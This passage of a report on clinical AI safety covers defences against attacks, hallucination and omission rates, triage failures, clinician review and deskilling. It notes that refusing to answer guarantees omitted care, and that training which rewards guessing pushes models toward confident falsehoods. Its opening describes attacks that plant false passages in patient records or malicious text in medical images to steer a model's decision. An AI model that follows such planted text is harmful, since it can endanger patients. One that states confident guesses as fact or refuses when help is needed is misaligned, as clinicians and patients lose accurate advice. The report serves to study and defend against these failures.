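Sakib and colleagues therefore check opinions against evidence. Their method first separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgment in the record supports the system's answer, the method compares every judgment with the findings alone and removes those the findings do not support. The system then decides again. This lowered the attack success rate to between 3.7% and 7.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean records. When the researchers asked the same models to check a false passage they had followed, separately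 from the decision, the models rejected it in 84–89% of cases.

The method is promising but not sufficient for an autonomous system. On a benchmark with free-text recommendations, 12–20% of answers to attacked cases were still harmful with the defence, compared with 27–33% without it. The method also relies on the findings being true, so a forged test result could corrupt both the original decision and the check. A second opinion from the same model is not enough on its own either, as Clusmann and colleagues found when having a second copy of each model look for malicious content in the images did not solve the problem.

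*Why Trust Your Agent?* argues for safety controls in the software around the model instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack. One such control is a hard limit, with which ordinary software blocks a forbidden drug or an excessive dose whatever the LLM recommends. Persuasive text cannot override the limit. But a 10 mg limit that blocks a 100 mg dose still allows 10 mg for a patient whose kidneys can tolerate only 2 mg. A stricter rule could use the patient's kidney test result, but an attacker could then alter that result.

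Provenance checks record where data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. For example, a digital signature from the scanner would let the hospital detect text added to an image later. These checks are useful because hospitals often receive images from outside providers on discs or through servers with varying protection. However, a signature cannot show that the original content was correct, and an attacker who takes over a doctor's account could sign a false note as that doctor.

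Verifying the origin of all the text in an LLM's training data is much harder. Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's output instead, by comparing its statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drug treats which disease. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a report on the technology site Hackster, says the method could catch about 90% of the harmful content. However, the knowledge graph needs regular updates so that the method does not reject new treatments.

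Logging limits how long an attack lasts, though it does not prevent one. If a clinic stores each input and output with the model version, investigators can find the first altered answer and contact every patient who received one. But they need a reason to look, which a clinic can create by sending the AI a few standard cases every day and comparing its answers with the correct ones. This could reveal changed instructions or a faulty new model, but not a false note in one patient's record. If the answers are wrong, the clinic should switch the AI off and use its fallback while someone investigates.

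## False and missing facts in AI output

An LLM can give dangerous advice even when its servers are working and nobody has tampered with its input. It may hallucinate, or it may leave out a fact or an action that the patient needs. Two detailed studies that counted both found that omissions made up most of the serious errors, although hallucinations get most of the attention.

### Why an LLM states falsehoods

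In the first stage of training, an LLM learns to predict text that carries no labels for true and false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this with learning from photographs of pets. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it cannot learn to tell a pet's birthday from a photograph, because there is no pattern to find. LLMs rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but many individual facts have no pattern for them to learn.

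Many medical facts appear in very few texts. Thousands of texts mention that penicillin can cause an allergic reaction, but the right dose of a rarely used drug for a patient on dialysis may appear in only one case report. If the model has not learned that dose, 5 mg and 50 mg are both plausible ways to complete a sentence about it.

The research paper behind OpenAI's post derives a minimum for how often this goes wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a mixture of statements, half of them true and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. They sort the mixture by the probability the model gives each statement, and count a statement as true if its probability is above a threshold. They then prove that

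share of the model's own statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the mixture sorted wrongly − (number of possible true statements / number of possible false ones) − calibration gap.

The last two terms are often small. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, and the calibration gap, which measures how far the model's probabilities are off overall, tends to be small after this first stage of training. A model whose probabilities misclassify 10% of the mixture will therefore produce falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. For facts without a pattern, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong, even if every training text is true. A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer, so the result does not make hallucination inevitable.

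The second stage of training discourages models from declining to answer. Developers refine and compare models using tests, most of which give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a person's birthday therefore scores better on average than declining, because the guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters add to the problem, because their ratings also steer training and they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

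A clinical LLM also works from an incomplete record. If a template has a line for allergies and nobody mentioned allergies during the visit, the model is likely to write "no known drug allergies" because so many notes contain that phrase. The correct entry is "unknown", but the model may need an explicit instruction to write that.

### Five kinds of error

AI summaries can include invented facts, which have no basis in the patient's record. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, GPT-4 summarised Irish intensive-care records. One summary included an invented plan to stop vasopressin and noradrenaline, two drugs that raise blood pressure, after the patient had left intensive care. The researchers considered this and the three other hallucinations they found to be of minor importance.

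An AI can misread a record that contains the correct fact. Wael Salloum, a co-founder of the clinical AI company Mendel, told MDedge about summaries that said "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found a similar problem in summaries of procedures to remove clots from the brain's arteries. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side of the body, and another 31% misidentified the artery that doctors had reopened.

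Wrong numbers can be harder to spot because the rest of the sentence is right. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, the model repeatedly suggested 4 mg of zoledronic acid, a bone-strengthening drug, every six months for three years. Doctors use that schedule for osteoporosis, but cancer patients typically get the drug every 3 to 12 weeks, generally for no more than two years. Three of the four experts called the advice incorrect and only one called it a hallucination, so published hallucination rates depend partly on who reviews the output.

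A false citation attributes a claim to a source that does not exist or does not contain the claim. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. In a clinic, a false citation could justify a dose with a trial that never took place, or with a real trial of another drug. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* reports that GPT-5 made both kinds of mistake when it assigned procedure codes to brain-tumour operations. Some codes did not exist, and others were real codes for something else.

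A hallucination rate on its own can make a poor summary look safe, because an omission leaves no false sentence to find. In the Irish study, ChatGPT and Llama 2 did not hallucinate, but their summaries were less complete than GPT-4's, which gave them fewer chances to state something false. One evaluator complained that a summary left out important treatments while including minor ones.

### Counting errors in clinical notes

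In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured both hallucinations and omissions. They had an LLM write 450 notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary-care consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

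| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The 3.45% omission rate is a share of the transcripts, which are much longer than the notes, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.47% hallucination rate, though people often quote the two together. A hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

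A rate of 1.47% per sentence adds up over a long note. If errors were independent, the chance that a 50-sentence note contains at least one hallucination would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^50 ≈ 52%.

The same calculation gives about a 28% chance of at least one major hallucination.

But errors in a note are not independent. If the model mistakes the left knee for the right, the examination, diagnosis and plan may all name the wrong knee. If hallucinations always came in groups of three and the average number per note stayed the same, only about 22% of 50-sentence notes would contain any. Those notes would be more misleading, because three false sentences that agree seem to confirm each other.

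The number of hallucinations also depends on how the LLM is set up. In one of the 18 experiments, the LLM first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. This experiment produced only 25 of the 450 notes but 54 of the 191 hallucinations. A company that introduced such a change in an update would make every clinic's notes worse on the same day.

Asgari and colleagues, whose preprint lists them as staff of the London company Tortus AI, were refining their own system on mock consultations. Noisy recordings and confused patients could well produce a higher rate than they found. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% for summaries of medical text. The range is wide partly because some rates are per sentence and others per answer, and a ten-sentence answer has ten chances to contain an error. In *AI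 for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, for example, evaluators found hallucinations in 3.3% to 10.0% of whole answers, depending on the system.

Few of these studies measure danger to patients. The checklist cites a review of 30 summarisation studies, only one of which had analysed that risk. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors in summaries of 100 visits had a low potential for harm on average, but this average does not rule out a few very dangerous errors.

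### How severe the harm could be

The NOHARM benchmark, mentioned earlier, grades the severity of harm directly. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used 100 real cases in which primary-care doctors at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice. Eight LLMs proposed both good and bad actions for each case, and physicians reduced these to 4,249 in total. Three physicians, most of them specialists, then rated each action on a nine-point scale for whether its benefit outweighed its harm and how severe the harm would be.

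A system could err by recommending a harmful action or by omitting a needed one. For a simple bladder infection, prescribing opioids for the pain would be harmful, and failing to prescribe a standard antibiotic would be an omission. An error counted as severe only if all three raters graded it severe.

| System | Severe errors in 100 cases | Cases with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|
| Best LLMs | 12 to 15 | 9% for the best |
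| Worst LLMs | About 40 | 22% for the worst |
| Reassurance only, in every case | 29 | 29% |

The last row shows a reference program that told every patient not to worry. The worst LLMs made more severe errors than this program but in fewer cases, so their errors were concentrated in certain patients.

Omissions accounted for 50.2% of all harmful errors and 76.6% of the severe ones. The benchmark's design explains part of this, because omissions also made up 63.9% of the severe errors by a program that chose actions at random. The list of actions came from LLMs, so it may lack needed actions that none of them proposed, and the benchmark would not have counted those omissions.

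Wu and colleagues gave 30 of the cases to ten specialists in internal medicine, who could search the internet and medical references but could not use AI. They scored the physicians and the models on safety, deducting points for each error according to its severity and giving a case zero if it had any severe error. The best LLM scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. The average LLM also produced complete plans more often than the physicians. The test was hard for the physicians as generalists, because other doctors had already found these cases difficult enough to ask a specialist. Still, the result is good evidence that the best models can be safer than a generalist working alone on such questions.

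All 31 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer and larger models were not reliably safer, so safety may not improve with each release.

### Emergencies that look mild

An omission is most dangerous when the missing advice is to go to hospital. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, in January 2026, and soon reported that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the service that month with 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether somebody had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

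The headline result was that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure represents 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two conditions. It under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In another 128 responses, about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, it never missed the emergency.

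A banner that offers a crisis line to suicidal users also appeared inconsistently. It appeared in all 16 versions of a case in which the patient had thought of a suicide method, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added laboratory results and vital signs. Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault because the added information had no obvious connection to the suicide risk.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated part of the test on six leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original prompts and also rewrote the cases in a patient's own style. The table shows how often the models sent the patient to the emergency department. Two AI judges converted written answers into letters, and the table gives both results where they disagreed.

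| Case | Original prompt, letter answer | Patient's style, written answer | Patient's style, letter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with test results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with test results | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

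The written answers scored worst, but every answer counted as a miss still advised the patient to see a doctor within a day or two. Many said to go to the emergency department if, for instance, a glucose reading was high. In another asthma case, the written answers scored higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it could answer in its own words, but in none of 25 when it had to choose a letter. A physician who checked a sample of the answers disagreed with the original study that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

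Given this criticism, the 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, and a good triage nurse would often give a sensible conditional answer too. But an autonomous service depends on the patient to carry out the plan, and a patient who is becoming confused from ketoacidosis may never check their glucose or send a second message.

Other researchers have planted a false detail in a question, such as a laboratory test that does not exist. Patients and hurried doctors can also introduce such details by mistake. Respan, a software vendor, reports that in one such study the models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in up to 83% of cases, and that a one-line warning in the prompt reduced the rate to 44.2%. It also cites a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 hallucinated in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. These figures are second-hand. They also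 come from questions meant to mislead the models, so they do not measure how often models hallucinate in ordinary consultations.

### How single errors become a tail risk

The asthma case shows how one model can repeat an error with every similar patient. ChatGPT Health's response hardly changed with the patient's race or sex, or with what friends said. Suppose that one in 10,000 of its 40 million daily users, or 4,000 people, has a similar asthma attack. At the rate in the test, about 3,500 of them would get the less urgent advice every day. They would make up less than 0.01% of users, so the service's average accuracy would hardly change.

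Using models from several companies might not prevent such errors. All six models in the replication, which came from three companies, usually failed to send the asthma patient without test results to the emergency department. If the original label is right, a hospital that switched from one of these models to another would still have faced the same error. Models can share errors because they learn from much of the same text.

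Fluent answers give little warning that they are wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for a birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Earlier research found that models' internal activity partly predicts whether an answer is correct. Software can also ask the same question several times and look for disagreement. This would have exposed the birthday guesses, but it would be much less useful for an error that the model repeats, like the asthma advice. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), ChatGPT Health's explanations often mentioned the dangerous findings and then reassured the patient anyway.

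Rare conditions are a particular concern because the training text contains little about them. Limited information about the patient also matters. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let the models answer in writing, 84.7% of the answers were acceptable for cases with test results, compared with 72.6% for cases with symptoms only. Asthma and diabetes are common, so testing an AI only on rare diagnoses would miss some of its dangerous gaps.

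### Newer models and human mistakes

Many hallucination rates come from models that companies have since replaced, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors, especially when it reasons. But the newer model made fewer errors than o4-mini on SimpleQA by declining more questions, and it gave slightly fewer correct answers. This is still an improvement, because a missing answer is easier to notice than a false one.

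Better instructions can reduce errors without a new model. Asgari and colleagues rewrote the prompt for their notes, for example by asking for every important negative finding and telling the model to write "unknown" where information was missing. In 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten. With numbers this small, the fall in hallucinations could be due to chance, but the fall in omissions is more convincing.

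Doctors also invent and omit things. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that a human-written note contains at least one error and four omissions on average. Their LLM's notes were similar or better, averaging 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, although the studies may have counted errors differently. Doctors did better in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, where evaluators rated physicians' notes at 4.50 out of 5 for patient safety and the LLM's at 4.06. That comparison dates from 2024, and a current model might score as well as the physicians did.

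It would be unfair to expect AI to make no errors when physicians make them too. But even if AI and physicians have the same error rate, their tail risks may still differ, because copies of a model tend to make the same errors.

### Retrieval, a second model and abstention

In retrieval, software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, so the model can copy a dose instead of guessing it. The meningioma study compared several ways of giving GPT-5 additional context, and the number of hallucinated codes ranged from two to 105. But procedure codes are ideal for lookup because each has one official definition. In NOHARM, the retrieval system LiSA 1.0 produced complete plans in 67.1% of cases, more than any other single system. Its number of severe errors, however, was statistically indistinguishable from that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model.

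Retrieval also fails when it finds a genuine document that does not apply to the patient. A search could easily turn up a source for the zoledronic acid schedule, because doctors use that schedule for osteoporosis. The researchers thought that telling GPT-5 to use only cancer guidelines would probably have prevented the mistake, but they left that instruction out so that the test would resemble ordinary use.

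A second model can review the first one's answer. Wu and colleagues instructed one or two further models to revise each recommendation to reduce harm. The top five teams of three models scored 8.0 percentage points higher for safety than the top five single models. Teams of models from different companies did better than three copies of one model, probably because their errors overlapped less. The 8.0-point gain may be overstated because the researchers tried many more teams than single models, and the best five of a larger group will look better partly by luck. Review by another model also does little to correct a mistake that most models share.

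Developers can encourage an AI to abstain, or decline to answer when it is unsure, by changing how they grade its answers. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related method, rewarding models for abstaining during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models, but the evidence comes from general tests such as mathematics problems.

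Software outside the model can also make it decline to answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports that combining instructions with an external check reduced hallucinations to between 0% and 4% on a 50-question test of three older models. Two of the models then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. At a similar rate, a clinic that sees 1,000 patients a day would send up to 100 of them to a clinician unnecessarily.

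Needless refusals are tolerable if a clinician is available to take over. If nobody takes over, refusing to answer avoids a possible hallucination but guarantees that something is omitted. In NOHARM, a reference program that recommended no tests or treatment made a severe error in more than a quarter of cases. Among the AI models tested, safety was highest at a moderate level of caution, and GPT-5 became safer when the researchers prompted it to recommend more.

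## The clinician as check and as reserve

Most safeguards against these failures depend on a clinician, who either catches the AI's mistakes while it runs or treats patients when it stops. The first job requires recognising a wrong answer, often within seconds, and the second requires a hospital to have enough clinicians who can still work without the AI. The same doctor could make an AI's results worse by reviewing them and still be essential during an outage, so evidence about one job is not enough to judge the other.

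### When review reduces harm

Emanuel's argument that a doctor who reviews a very accurate AI will spoil more answers than she saves depends on three rates. Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, and c the share of those errors that the clinician corrects. Let w be the rate of wrongful override, the share of the AI's correct answers that she replaces with wrong ones. After her review, the share of wrong answers is

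e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. Review therefore reduces mistakes only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w.

Suppose a clinician corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, her review reduces the error rate to 6.8%. If the AI is wrong in only 1%, her review raises the rate to about 2.5%, because in 1,000 cases she corrects five answers and wrongly overrides about 20. At these rates, review adds more errors than it corrects whenever the AI's error rate is below about 3.8%.

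These counts treat every mistake as equally bad. The table instead counts a wrongful override, such as ordering an unnecessary blood test, as one unit of harm. It assumes that an AI error, such as telling a patient with a heart attack to stay at home, does 20 times as much harm.

| AI error rate | Mistakes per 100 patients, AI alone | Mistakes after review | Harm, AI alone | Harm after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
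| 10% | 10 | 6.8 | 200 | 102 |
| 1% | 1 | 2.5 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |

At an error rate of 1%, review more than doubles the number of mistakes but reduces harm by 40%. If a trial counted only mistakes, its results would support removing the reviewer, even though she prevents half of the worst outcomes.

The ratio of 20 to 1 is an assumption. With an AI that is wrong in 1% of cases, review reduces harm if an AI error is at least four times as bad as a wrongful override. But the clinicians in the Kenyan trial rarely followed the LLM's most serious alerts in full, and ignoring a correct one can be as dangerous as a wrong answer from an AI.

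The last row is Emanuel's example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, and here review increases harm even at 20 to 1. But if a faulty update made the AI wrong for one patient in 20, review would cut that day's harm per 100 patients from 100 units to 52. If such a day came once in 2,000, review would add one unit on each of the 1,999 ordinary days and prevent 48 on the bad one, so it would increase average harm while greatly reducing harm on the worst day.

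### How many errors clinicians catch

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, lowers c. Researchers can measure it by counting how often a wrong output overturns an initially correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) applies this method to pathologists.

Estimates of c vary widely. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the false reading in a quarter of cases, so they caught about 75%, but 10% of the cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which 27 radiologists did much worse. They received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced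 group still reached the right answer 19.8% of the time, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors named the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of all their cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors given error-free advice.

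The trial's abstract does not include c, but a rough estimate is possible. If the doctors with flawed advice did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, they were right in about 62% of the altered cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the LLM, so some of these doctors may never have seen the false advice. Those who did read it therefore probably caught less than 62% of the errors.

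Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report enough detail to calculate both c and w. They built CORA, an LLM system that looks up dermatology texts and cites them with its answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could change their own answers. The published counts for the 736 decisions imply the following results.

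| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

The physicians caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors, so c is about 34%, and they gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, so w is about 10%. CORA alone would have been wrong in 12.5% of cases, while the physicians with CORA were wrong in 17.4%. At these rates, review would reduce the number of errors only if the AI were wrong in more than 24% of cases. At CORA's actual error rate, review would reduce harm if each AI error were at least 2.2 times as harmful as a wrongful override.

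The order of the steps may have raised w. In 61 of the 67 cases, the physician had already chosen a wrong answer and kept it. A clinician who sees the AI's answer first might override it less often, but she might also catch fewer errors. Algorithm aversion, which according to epocrates appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice, could also partly explain why physicians kept their answers. But they may also have good reason to be confident in their own answers most of the time.

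The same physicians look much better as a reserve. Alone, they answered 70.8% of the questions correctly. If CORA went offline, relying on them would seriously reduce accuracy, but a service without physicians would have no answers.

### Convincing errors and tired reviewers

An average value of c hides large differences between errors. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each cited text supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and the physicians had been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. A cited text can be about the right disease without supporting the claim, and a hurried reader may not notice.

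These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have judged a text supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. The pattern is still worrying, because fluent falsehoods with plausible sources are the hallucinations a reviewer most needs to catch.

The citations also reduced wrongful overrides, so removing them would not solve the problem. When CORA was right and physicians were wrong, they switched to its answer in 76.9% of cases with a supportive citation and 34% without one. Anything that makes clinicians trust an AI more is likely to lower both w and c. That is a good trade when the AI is usually right and its errors are mild, but not when its errors are rare and deadly.

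The effort of overriding has a similar effect. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives a medical example in which a specialist sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but the AI marks it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's reading, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. The paper concludes that a clinician in the loop is not a reliable failsafe, although American, European and World Health Organization guidance all recommend one.

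AHRQ, the US agency for health-care research and quality, warns that clinicians may also become less vigilant when an AI is seldom wrong, and miss the few errors it makes. The Pakistani trial put errors in half of the cases, which may have made the doctors suspicious. A reviewer who sees errors in only one of every 1,000 cases would probably catch a smaller share of them, so c is likely to fall as AI improves. Planting occasional errors, which software removes before they can affect a patient, would show how far c has fallen.

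*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary practice, compared the notes of specialists who received a chatbot's report on the patient with those of specialists who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the specialists had not simply copied the chatbot, but this does not show how often they would have noticed a false report.

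Even a poor reviewer can be useful as an alarm. Suppose a faulty update makes an AI give dangerous advice, and each reviewer has only a 20% chance of recognising it. Review then fails to protect four in five of the affected patients. But if the reviewers judge independently, there is a 99% chance that they catch at least one of the first 20 errors. If the reviewer who catches it reports it and somebody can switch the AI off, later patients benefit. A clinician who corrects the answer without reporting it protects only her own patient, and nobody will report an error that looks right to every clinician.

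### Does using AI erode skill?

The best-known evidence of deskilling, which means losing a skill by relying on a machine for it, comes from colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks inside the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

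Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared their unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced with those in the three months after.

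| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. The doctors found more with the AI than without it in the same months, but no more than they had found before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials may therefore have overstated the benefit of such systems, if doctors in the comparison group had become less careful from using the AI.

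This was a before-and-after study without a control group. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so workload could explain the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the effect. The two centres with the highest rates at the start fell the most, which could be partly chance, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

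A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the earlier study. This trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then dropped to 36.3%. After adjustment, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

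The Norwegian trial could have missed a moderate decline. The experienced doctors' results are consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and ordinary learning over the two years could have hidden some loss of skill.

Both results may be right, because the studies measured doctors at different times. The Polish doctors worked without the AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and had months to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. It may even be a lapse of attention, since a few months seems a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. The Polish result is more relevant to clinicians as a reserve, because an outage takes the AI away without warning and most outages end before anyone has had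 time to readjust.

Other work is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than conventionally trained doctors, but the study covered only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The prediction that physicians who rely on LLMs will forget how to diagnose therefore extrapolates from spotting polyps to a very different task.

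### How a reserve shrinks

Full autonomy would be a harsher test than any of these studies. The Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. Clinicians backing up an autonomous service would get no routine practice, because the AI would handle every ordinary case and send them only the difficult ones. They might become very good at unusual problems but slow at the sore throats and blood-pressure checks that would make up most of the queue in an outage.

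Staff numbers would fall too. Suppose a clinic with 20 clinicians introduces an autonomous system and stops hiring, and 8% of the clinicians leave each year. After ten years, about nine remain. If lack of practice has also made them a quarter slower, the clinic can treat only a third as many patients without the AI as it once could. Nobody would notice while the AI was working. Replacing the clinicians who left would take years, because new doctors need to learn on ordinary cases that the AI now handles.

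Some skills would survive because, as epocrates notes, physical procedures still need clinicians. But a surgeon who operates every day may not be ready to adjust the drugs of 50 people with heart failure.

Clinicians may also remember less about their patients when AI writes their notes. AHRQ describes the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they have produced it themselves. If a cyberattack takes down both the AI and the patient record, a clinician's memory may be the only quick source of those details.

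Hospitals already doubt that they could manage a long outage. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* reports a Black Book Research survey of 284 people who buy cybersecurity for European hospitals. When asked whether their hospital could run safely without its core electronic records, 59% were confident about 24 hours, 32% about 48 hours and 14% about 72 hours. These are the opinions of security buyers, who may not know the wards well. But the decline is plausible, because a hospital can postpone discharges and routine tests for a day, but by the third day the backlog becomes dangerous. Ransomware attacks have kept some hospitals offline for weeks.

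A quarter of those surveyed said their hospital had run a full clinical downtime simulation in the past year. Another 32% said it had never run one or had only held a tabletop exercise, or did not know when the last exercise took place. About 78% of boards received general reports on cyber risk, but only 31% received figures on whether care could continue.

### Drills, practice and hand-over

A full drill can reveal problems that a discussion would miss, such as paper forms that run out after four hours or a laboratory whose telephone number is stored only in the record system. It can also show how many patients the staff can treat per hour without the AI. Drills can't do much for diagnostic skill, because a few hours a year is too little practice.

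A hospital could reduce the risk of drills with real patients by keeping the AI running but hiding its answers from the clinicians. A supervisor would see the answers and step in if the AI identified an emergency that the clinicians had missed. Comparing the AI's answers with the clinicians' decisions would also give the hospital an up-to-date measure of how well its clinicians work without the AI.

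Clinicians could practise regularly by recording their own decisions in a sample of cases before seeing the AI's answer, as the physicians in the CORA experiment did. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the clinician finds out when their decision differs from the AI's. This takes time, and in Liu and colleagues' review, clinicians gained less from AI when they decided first. Doing this in one case in ten would limit that loss.

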